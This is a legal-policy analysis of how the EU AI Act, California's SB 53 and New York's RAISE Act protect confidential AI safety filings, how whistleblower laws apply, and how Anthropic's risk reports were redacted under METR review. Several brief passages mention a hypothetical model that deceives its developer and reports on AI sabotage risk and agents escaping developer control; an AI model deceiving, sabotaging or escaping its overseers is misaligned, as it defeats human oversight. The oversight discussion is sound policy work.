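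Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, if a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. The paragraph refers to "regulatory authorities", so a government body that tests models but doesn't regulate them, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, may not qualify. It is also unclear whether a state agency such as OES would count as an authority of a "third country". In either case, the Commission could instead ask the developer for consent to share the information.

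### How general-purpose models come under it

Article 78 probably covers information about general-purpose models, although much of it seems to have been written for AI products and paragraph 2 mentions the risk posed by "AI systems", not models. Article 53 sets out the duties of all providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation for the AI Office, and Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply Article 78 to any information or documentation obtained under those articles, including trade secrets.

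Article 55 doesn't name Frameworks or Model Reports, but signatories submit them to show that they comply with it, so Article 55(3) should cover them. If a court disagreed, Article 78(1) would still protect them, because it covers everything officials obtain in carrying out their tasks. Article 78(1) also protects documents the Commission demands under Article 91 and what it learns by testing a model under Article 92.

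Article 53(7) may also cover some private companies. Article 53 requires a model's developer to give technical information to businesses that build products with the model, and these businesses obtain it "pursuant to" the article just as the AI Office does. But Article 78 otherwise deals with people who apply the Act, so a careful developer would also put a confidentiality clause in its contracts with these businesses.

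### Start date and the 2026 amendments

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025. Point (b) of the EU AI Act's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists it among the provisions that started on that date, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* gives the same date. One online edition of the article instead gives 2 August 2026, when the Act in general began to apply. The earlier date makes sense because developers' duties began that day and officials could have started receiving documents immediately.

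The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change Article 78 but added rules for some of the same companies. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which would include a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. Under the new Article 75a, the office may use information it collects about these systems only for the purposes of the Act. Article 78 has no equally explicit limit for models.

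The new Article 75d also covers disclosure in a case against the company. The company can see the AI Office's file on terms the two sides negotiate, subject to the protection of others' business secrets. If they can't agree, the office sets the terms. The company can't see the office's internal documents. Confidentiality doesn't prevent the office from disclosing whatever it needs to prove a violation.

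### Requests under Regulation 1049/2001

The EU's freedom-of-information law, Regulation 1049/2001, lets any EU citizen or resident ask the Commission for documents it holds, including those it received from companies. This covers Model Reports in the AI Office's files.

By the reasoning in *Commission v Agrofert* (2012), the Commission couldn't refuse a request for a Model Report just by citing Article 78. It would have to rely on an exception in the access regulation, Regulation 1049/2001, though Article 78 would help to show why the exception applied. In *Agrofert*, a dispute over documents from a merger review, the Court of Justice held that neither the access regulation nor the merger regulation took priority, and that institutions had to apply the two consistently.

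The Commission must withhold any part of a report whose release would undermine public security, which should include a set of tasks for making a pathogen. It must also protect commercial interests and the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. A company has a right to give its view in doubtful cases, but the Commission decides.

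The regulation therefore contains the kind of balancing test that was removed from the Code's rule on public summaries. A public summary may omit a company's reasons for releasing a model, but if someone asks the AI Office for those reasons, officials must consider the public interest in disclosing them. Officials don't often find that interest decisive, because courts expect the person asking to explain why the particular document matters, not just that transparency is good.

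The Commission may also be able to refuse disclosure without reading the report line by line. The Court of Justice has accepted a general presumption that releasing files from state aid, merger and cartel cases would do harm. But in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), it let the European Medicines Agency release most of a drug company's clinical study report because the company hadn't shown specifically how disclosure would harm it. A Model Report submitted routinely is more like that study report than a cartel file. The presumption would be easier to defend once the AI Office had opened a case against the developer.

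### Does secrecy through a regulator serve the public?

The EU approach relies on officials to read information the public can't see. Scholars disagree about whether this is enough. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale defended "qualified transparency", in which experts and regulators inspect a company's secrets on the public's behalf. In a 2020 article, *Access to Algorithms*, Hannah Bloch-Wehba argued for much more public access, at least to the algorithms governments use, through freedom-of-information law and the constitutional right of access.

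Pasquale's approach suits the most dangerous material, because a company can be held to account without publishing a pathogen protocol. It also lets a regulator examine a valuable training method without making it public. But it works only if the regulator has enough skill and independence to find problems, and the public can't easily check whether it does. If an official reads an alarming result and does nothing, confidentiality also hides that inaction from the public.

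Oxford Law Blogs (2025) raises practical difficulties. Investigators have to weigh what they need against commercial confidentiality, which has constitutional protection, and AI companies arrange their operations to take advantage of differences between legal systems. The post acknowledges that the AI Act limits this tactic because it covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

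The 2026 amendments help a little with both concerns. They require the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", although what that means will depend on the annual budget. They also require the office to publish its decisions in cases about AI systems, including the company's name, the main content and any penalty, with due regard for confidential information. These decisions would let outsiders judge the regulator without reading everything it read, but Article 78 doesn't require the office to publish its decisions about models.

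### What the states exempt from public-records requests

California and New York receive less material than the AI Office and protect it in narrower terms. The table compares California's act with New York's Senate bill.

| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from public-records law | Critical safety incident reports; reports of internal-use assessments; reports by certain employees about dangers or violations | Critical safety incident reports; reports of internal-use assessments; any report the DFS office passes to another government body |
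| Protection of internal-use reports | "All necessary precautions" | "All reasonable precautions" |
| Staff who may read internal-use reports | Those with "a specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" |
| Who may receive copies | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other "governmental entities" |
| Risks of sharing | Officials "shall strongly consider" them | The office "may consider" them |

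An exemption protects documents less than Article 78 does, because it doesn't normally forbid the agency to release them voluntarily. OES could publish an incident report if hospitals needed to know about the incident, unless another law, such as one protecting trade secrets, prevented it. This flexibility is useful in an emergency but gives developers less certainty.

The acts restrict access inside the agency only for internal-use reports. California's standard is stricter because an employee must need the information for a specific reason, whereas New York's office can authorize more people. Neither act has a similar rule for incident reports, except perhaps those about internal use. This is odd because a report on how someone stole a model's weights could help someone else do the same. The acts also set no security standard and no deadline for deleting information.

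The exemptions seem to cover incident reports from the public as well as from developers, since both groups file through the same official channel. A person who files a report can still publish their own copy.

### Passing reports to other agencies

Before sharing a report, California's Attorney General and OES must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may consider the same risks but does not have to. New York's act also lists reasons that could favor sharing, such as the severity of an incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies. Neither act forbids sharing when the risks are high, so this wording will probably affect officials' habits more than the outcome of any lawsuit.

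A report may lose some protection when OES shares it with the Legislature or the federal government. California's exemption is from the California Public Records Act, which doesn't apply to either. The Legislature is subject to a separate open-records law, and a federal agency would have to find an exemption in the federal Freedom of Information Act, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. OES can reduce the risk by getting a promise of confidentiality before it shares the report. Under California law, an agency that gives an exempt document to a member of the public usually can't refuse it to others, but it keeps the exemption if it shares the document with a government agency that agrees to treat it as confidential.

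New York addressed this problem by exempting any report that the DFS office sends to another government body. But a New York statute can only bind New York agencies. If the office sent an incident report to Texas, a records request there would come under Texas law.

This limitation matters for Narayan's September 2026 proposal that New York share its filings with other states through a platform that financial regulators already have. New York's act seems to permit this, because it allows sharing with other "governmental entities" and doesn't limit these to the state's own agencies. Under the proposal, other states would learn about risks from unreleased models without having to pass their own reporting laws.

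A secure platform would protect the reports better from hackers than from public-records requests. Financial regulation offers a partial model. States license mortgage lenders through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, and under federal law, confidentiality rules continue to apply to information that companies submit to it. Regulators can share that information without losing the protection. Congress wrote that rule for financial oversight, so it might not cover a report about a rogue AI model. New York would need a confidentiality agreement with each state, and should check that the other state's law would allow that state to honor it.

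California might not be able to share information in return. Its incident reports can be shared with "appropriate state agencies," which most naturally means California's own agencies, and OES might not be allowed to share the internal-use summaries.

### Two gaps in the exemptions

Neither state's list of exemptions includes an unredacted framework. The omission would matter if an attorney general subpoenaed the full text or New York's DFS office began to require it.

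California's general laws would probably fill the gap. The Public Records Act exempts records of investigations by the Attorney General. Section 11183 of the Government Code makes it a crime for officials to reveal confidential business information from subpoenaed documents, except in limited circumstances such as court testimony.

New York's protection is less complete. Suppose the DFS office required full frameworks, and one company's included three passages it had redacted from the public version: a plan of the network that holds its model weights, an unpublished test method, and an admission that it had postponed a safeguard to save money. If a journalist requested the document, New York's freedom-of-information law would let the office withhold the network plan, because releasing it could jeopardize the company's computer security, and the test method, because it is a trade secret. The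 office would probably have to release the admission, which would be a good result because the company had no lawful ground for redacting it.

The gap therefore mostly means that withholding material would take more work and be less certain to succeed. An express exemption would let the office refuse the whole request instead of defending each passage it withheld. New York courts interpret the general exemptions narrowly and expect whoever opposes disclosure to prove that one applies. The office couldn't create an express exemption through its own regulations, because one has to come from a statute. A company could fairly ask the Legislature to add frameworks to the list before it had to file one.

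The other gap looks like a copying error. Section 1422(6) of New York's act exempts a report of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to file these reports is in section 1422. California's matching cross-reference is correct. New York's drafters seem to have moved the duty to another section without updating the cross-reference.

A court would probably find that the exemption covers the summaries, because otherwise it would protect nothing. The wording can also be read that way. Section 1421 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and to follow that framework, so the assessments take place "pursuant to" section 1421 even though the summaries go to the state under section 1422. The act also tells the office to set up a way to submit the summaries "confidentially". Still, someone who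 wanted the summaries could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them. Lawmakers could easily remove the doubt by changing one section number before the first summaries arrive in 2027.

### The annual reports

The public will learn something about the confidential filings from annual reports. Starting 1 January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. New York's reports begin a year later and go to the governor and legislative leaders.

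New York's report could be more informative than California's. California's act requires OES to report only on incidents, while New York's office must also include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, along with recommended changes to the law. The office could therefore describe trends in the internal-use summaries, such as several developers finding their unreleased models harder to monitor.

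Neither act expressly requires the agency to publish its report. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), a local radio station's account of the Governor's announcement, describes New York's as an "annual public report", while Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) mentions only the officials who receive it. Whether the agency publishes the report should make little practical difference, because the exemptions don't cover the annual reports and anyone could request a copy.

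The content of the reports is a bigger problem. Both states must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies build frontier models, and serious incidents should be rare, so even a short description could identify the developer. If OES received only one incident report in a year, about a model that deceived its developer, it would have nothing to aggregate. It could disclose that one incident occurred and perhaps which of the four legal categories it belonged to, but it might have to omit how the model deceived the developer.

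California's figures could also be incomplete. Both states may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. New York requires these developers to send its office a copy of each federal report, but California doesn't, so OES could publish a count of zero in a year when federal officials received several reports.

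## Whistleblower exceptions to confidentiality

An employee who has read the redacted text can tell whether the developer's reason for redacting it is true. California's and New York's attorneys general need a subpoena to see that text, and they rarely issue one without some sign of trouble, which an employee can provide. Employees may also know about a bad result that the developer left out of a summary, where no visible redaction would show outsiders that something was missing.

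Employees can be wrong, for example if they see a failed test but never hear about the retest that explained it. A confidential report to an official who can demand the rest of the file handles this problem better than a leak does.

### What keeps employees quiet

Developers normally require staff to sign non-disclosure agreements and can sue anyone who breaks one. If the disclosed information is a trade secret, they can also sue under trade secret law. If the disclosure was willful and malicious, a US federal court can award the company its losses plus up to twice that amount as punishment. Employees who see a redaction labeled "trade secret" can therefore infer that the company may treat disclosing the information as theft.

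The company can also dismiss the employee, because most American workers have no general right to keep their jobs. An AI researcher who leaves early may lose shares worth more than several years' salary.

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

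OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promise not to criticize the company. But they still had to keep its secrets, and that duty was a bigger obstacle to revealing redacted information than the ban on criticism.

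In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave little help because they protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks the employees feared weren't illegal. The letter asked companies to tolerate public disclosure of risk-related information once other channels had failed. California's law addresses some of these complaints, but it doesn't protect public disclosure.

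### Who and what section 1107.1 protects

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. The section forbids a frontier developer from preventing or punishing certain disclosures by a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

A researcher who tests models for help with biological weapons clearly qualifies for whistleblower protection under SB 53, and a recruiter who happens to see an alarming memo doesn't. Many other employees' status is less clear. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that anyone who works on information security might qualify, because the theft of model weights is one kind of critical safety incident. The Labor Code's definition includes thefts that cause only property damage, unlike the reporting rules for developers.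 But a court could limit protection to a company's safety team, or to the few members of that team who work on catastrophic risks.

That uncertainty discourages reports, since employees have to guess whether the law covers them before they speak. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility. LawAI acknowledges an argument for protecting only a narrow group, which is that the people who manage these risks are best placed to judge them. But that is a reason for officials to give their reports more weight, and it doesn't justify leaving everyone else unprotected.

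The section protects two kinds of disclosure. The first applies when an employee reasonably believes that the developer's work creates a catastrophic risk that is a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. The risk must meet the act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that a human directed wouldn't count. LawAI worries that employees can't estimate casualties or damage from a new technology and will stay silent.

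The second route is open to an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53. It is much more useful to someone worried about a redaction, because the employee doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger. An unnecessary redaction, a false explanation for a redaction and a failure to follow the published framework are all violations. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this route when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only for catastrophic risks.

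### Where a covered employee can report

Section 1107.1 protects disclosures to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. California exempts their reports from its public-records law, so a company can't obtain them through a records request.

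OES is not on the list, although it receives the developers' own incident reports and internal-use summaries. An employee who tells OES about a violation should be protected under California's general whistleblower law, but one who tells OES about a danger that breaks no law may not be. It is safer to tell the Attorney General, who can pass the report on to OES.

Journalists aren't on the list either, so Section 1107.1 wouldn't protect an employee whom a developer fired for giving them confidential information. AI employees do talk to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources.

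Leaving out the press has a sensible purpose, since a reporter can't easily tell whether a redacted paragraph would help someone build a weapon, and can't take it back after publishing it. But it leaves an employee with no one else to report to if officials do nothing. LawAI doubts that officials could do much about a danger that breaks no law, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act and no federal agency has established jurisdiction.

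### Contracts, internal reports and proof

A developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these disclosures. Because the ban covers enforcement, it should apply to agreements that employees signed before 2026. It doesn't void the whole agreement, so a developer can still forbid an employee from giving the same information to a competitor.

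The section is less clear about when a contract "prevents" disclosure. An agreement that makes an employee forfeit $2 million in shares for calling the Attorney General doesn't stop the call, but a court would probably treat it as preventing disclosure, since the penalty would deter most people. Former employees are a harder problem. The section refers only to a "covered employee", so a developer might argue that it no longer protects someone who has resigned.

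Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. At least quarterly, they must also share reports and responses with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A director who had seen only the company's public documents could learn this way that a redaction hid a bad result.

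An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that this leaves a gap. Someone who honestly passes on a poorly supported rumor has used the channel properly, but may have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and fires them.

If a dispute reaches court, the employee must first show that the protected disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. Suppose a tester calls the hotline and the developer dismisses her three weeks later, saying it was cutting costs. If the timing and a few emails persuade the court that her call played a part, the developer would need strong evidence, such as a list of job cuts it drew up before the call.

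This rule helps because employers and fired employees often dispute the reason for a firing. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her departure had nothing to do with her concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Section 1107.1 might not have applied, because she had raised child safety and the section covers only catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53.

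A court can order a developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. LawAI puts the state's own penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking SB 53's publication rules, so a large developer would worry more about damages and bad publicity.

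### Other staff under section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in every industry, and SB 53 expressly preserves it. It covers both public and private employees, according to a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the employer has violated a federal or state statute, or a local, state or federal rule. A developer's accountant or sales engineer can therefore report an unlawful redaction to a manager or to any government or law enforcement agency.

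These employees can't rely on the section to report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 narrowed this gap indirectly by making more conduct illegal. For example, if a developer ignores a promise in its own framework, any employee can now report that as a violation.

The exclusion of contractors is a larger gap. Developers often hire contractors to probe models for weaknesses or run safety tests, so these contractors may know exactly what a redacted page contains. LawAI notes that neither section covers them, although a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat that person as an employee.

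### Federal protections

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects whistleblowers from liability under federal and state trade secret law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). A person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity covers contractors too. Employers who leave notice of it out of their confidentiality agreements can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the federal act.

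The immunity from trade secret suits covers only suspected violations of law, so an employee who reports a lawful catastrophic danger is protected from retaliation in California but has no clear immunity from a trade secret suit. A court would have good reason to read the California section as protecting the employee from such a suit, since a successful one would defeat the section's purpose. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into files, and the employee may have to prove that it applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a suit against a man who had given company documents to his lawyer, because the court didn't yet have the facts needed to establish the immunity.

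The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 is simpler and in one way stronger. It bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating with the agency's staff about a possible violation of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An action can impede communication without preventing it. In 2015 the agency fined the contractor KBR $130,000 for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to get its lawyers' approval before discussing them, although the agency knew of no one whom this requirement had stopped.

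SEC Rule 21F-17, which bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency, applies to private companies too. It would help an AI employee only if the hidden information suggested such a violation, such as the company telling investors that a model had passed a test it failed. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule by requiring employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action on the complaint.

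A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would fill several of the remaining gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in the US Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties. His office said in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage disclosures to the government.

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to meet a 50-victim threshold. The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, among others, but not to the press. A worker who won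 a retaliation claim would get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee, and *S. 1792*, a page on the bill tracker LegisLetter, lists no later action. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. Another bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions.

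### New York's general law

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is better in several respects than California's AI-specific rule. Section 740 protects employees, former employees and individual contractors, whatever their job. They can report anything they reasonably believe violates a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that serious harm to a single person can be enough.

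Section 740's main drawback is that an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger and cases where the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence or conceal the problem. The section also doesn't expressly ban contracts that prevent disclosure, and it doesn't require an anonymous channel. Like California's sections, it doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

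### The two EU directives

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of many EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. Before then, someone who reported an AI Act breach was protected only if the report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

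The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, former staff, and a whistleblower's colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation over the report. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it, and people can also report attempts to conceal a breach.

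A person who meets these conditions isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Article 21(7) treats their disclosure of a trade secret as lawful. If the employer punishes them, a court must presume the punishment was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. This rule is easier for the employee than California's test. Contracts can't waive these rights.

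Unlike the American laws, the directive also protects some people who go public. A person can do so after reporting to an authority, with or without telling the employer, if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. A person can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an official report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

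These conditions give the authority a deadline, which California's law doesn't. They also require the employee to judge whether a danger is "imminent", which can be difficult. A model that might help someone make a weapon next year could be very dangerous without being an imminent danger, and an employee who misjudges this may lose protection.

Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive is a partial fallback. It requires courts to reject a trade secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest, or who was exercising freedom of expression. The article doesn't specify who must receive the information, and "wrongdoing" need not be illegal. An employee who went to a newspaper too early could therefore defeat the trade secret claim, but Article 5 doesn't restrict dismissal, so they could still lose their job.

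The AI Office opened its own reporting channel on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). People with a professional connection to a model provider can submit documents anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Anonymity is useful even when whistleblowers have legal protection. In the *Adams* case, a Hoffmann-La Roche employee suffered because the Commission let the company work out who he was.

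Signatories of the Code of Practice make a weaker commitment. Measure 8.3 requires them to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists signs of one, including telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who give authorities information about systemic risks that the workers reasonably believe to be true. The March 2025 draft had made non-retaliation a separate commitment. Now that it is only an example, the AI Office can ask about it, but an employee couldn't win a lawsuit by citing it.

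### A redaction that may hide a failed test

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 50 percent on a test of planning cyberattacks. In its transparency report for a new model, the developer describes the result as "within our limits" and redacts the score as a trade secret. An employee on the testing team remembers that the model scored 58 percent and knows that the developer released it without adding safeguards.

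The table compares the rules that might protect her.

| | California, section 1107.1 | California, section 1102.5 | New York, section 740 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Almost anyone with a work connection |
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks only | No | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Only if the conduct defeats a rule's purpose |
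| Outside recipients | The Attorney General and federal authorities | Any government or law enforcement agency | Public bodies, normally after telling the employer | Competent authorities, including the AI Office |
| The press | No | No | No | On conditions |

In California, she is almost certainly a covered employee. She should report a violation rather than a catastrophic danger, because then she doesn't have to estimate deaths or damage. The company seems to have committed three violations: breaking its framework, misleading readers about the result, and redacting a number that would reveal very little to competitors. If a later test explains the score, she is still protected as long as her belief was reasonable.

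A whistleblower who knows a redacted test score can call the Attorney General's hotline and give the score, the test date and the file name. She doesn't need to copy the file, and copying it could expose her to a claim that she took it without permission. The developer has to keep the redacted score for five years, so the Attorney General can demand it, which is probably the most valuable use of the retention rule. Federal law gives her immunity from a trade secret suit because she is reporting a suspected violation to an official in confidence.

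A sales engineer who saw the same score could make the same report under section 1102.5. An outside tester on a short contract would have the federal immunity but probably no claim if the developer canceled the contract in retaliation.

In New York, from January 2027, the outside tester would also be protected. Either of them would normally have to raise the matter with the company first. They could argue that a company that has already hidden the score is likely to conceal the evidence, but a single redaction may not be enough to prove that, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise reporting internally first. They could then go to the Attorney General or the DFS office.

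Now suppose she works in the company's Paris office, and the company has signed the Code. The AI Office should already have the score, because the full Model Report must include every relevant test result. If the score is there, she is telling officials only that the public version is misleading, which they could have discovered by comparing it with the Model Report. Her disclosure is much more serious if the company left the score out of the Model Report or changed it, because the AI Office would then have incomplete or false information.

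She should describe the breach carefully, because the Code is voluntary and removing a number from a public summary doesn't by itself violate the AI Act. Releasing a model without dealing with a known risk may violate Article 55, and the redaction is then evidence of concealment. If the AI Office takes no appropriate action within the time limit, she can give the story to a newspaper, but she should leave out test details that would help an attacker.

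A frontier developer's employee is least protected if she works in San Francisco and reports to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office's reporting tool would accept her report, but the office isn't a "federal authority" under section 1107.1, and the American trade secret immunity covers only disclosures to federal, state and local officials. She might also struggle to use a European employment law against an American employer. This is a serious gap in an otherwise generous European system, because developers' main safety teams are largely in the United States. She would be safer reporting to California's Attorney General or using the European tool anonymously.

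### Cases so far

No public court case appears to rely on section 1107.1 yet. The closest is a suit that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed in Santa Clara County in June 2026. Kim alleges that he repeatedly told supervisors the company was neglecting safety while developing its Grok chatbot, and that it fired him in September 2025 before he could present his concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

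xAI fired Kim more than three months before section 1107.1 took effect. A law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, discusses the case under section 1102.5 instead. If Kim relies on that section, he will have to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a violation of law, not just a bad safety decision. The case could clarify how specific an AI employee's internal warning has to be.

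Employees may have made whistleblower reports that the public can't see. The first official evidence of these should come in 2027, when the California Attorney General publishes the first annual report on them.

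## What developers have redacted so far

The best-documented redactions since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 are in documents that no statute required, most of them Anthropic's. The company publishes risk reports under its own safety policy, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has read the full versions of several. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

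Redactions under California's law are harder to survey because the act doesn't create a register of them. Anyone who wants to know how often Amazon or xAI uses the redaction clause has to read every version of every framework and transparency report.

### Reviewers who read the full text

Companies and evaluators were already dealing with redactions before SB 53. In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 after OpenAI reviewed the text. Lucas Sato, writing for METR on the forum LessWrong, said the report left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that a company review was reasonable for a public report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. Readers couldn't check whether the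 omissions mattered, but they knew what kind of material had been left out.

Two months later, Anthropic let METR judge its redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the risk that two Claude models, acting on their own, would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts and answered requests for further non-public evidence. METR found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

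Readers of the public version couldn't have checked either point themselves. But METR cautioned that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

METR and Anthropic repeated the arrangement in early 2026 for a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had access to the unredacted text, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again covered both the company's argument and its redactions. METR thought Anthropic generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved some parts.

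According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic didn't ask for comments on any specific redactions in its February 2026 risk report. But the report relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how employees used the models. Anthropic published only summaries of the results, and METR didn't review whether that was appropriate.

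A reviewer who checks only the redactions can therefore miss most of what a company has withheld. To judge the February report, METR would have had to check whether each summary fairly described the data behind it, which takes much longer than reading a few redacted paragraphs.

The evidence about other companies is thinner. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. A company could still have redacted a lot of text that METR considered minor. METR's publication list includes no comparable review of Amazon, Microsoft or xAI.

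### The November 2026 assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimated how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much of any speed-up came from AI. This matters because a model that helps build a better model could make progress too fast for outsiders to oversee.

Anthropic gave METR unusually good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) includes METR's own list of what it saw, which covers figures on each stage of training, the computing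 power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of its speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither sought nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from METR's text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping rivals move faster.

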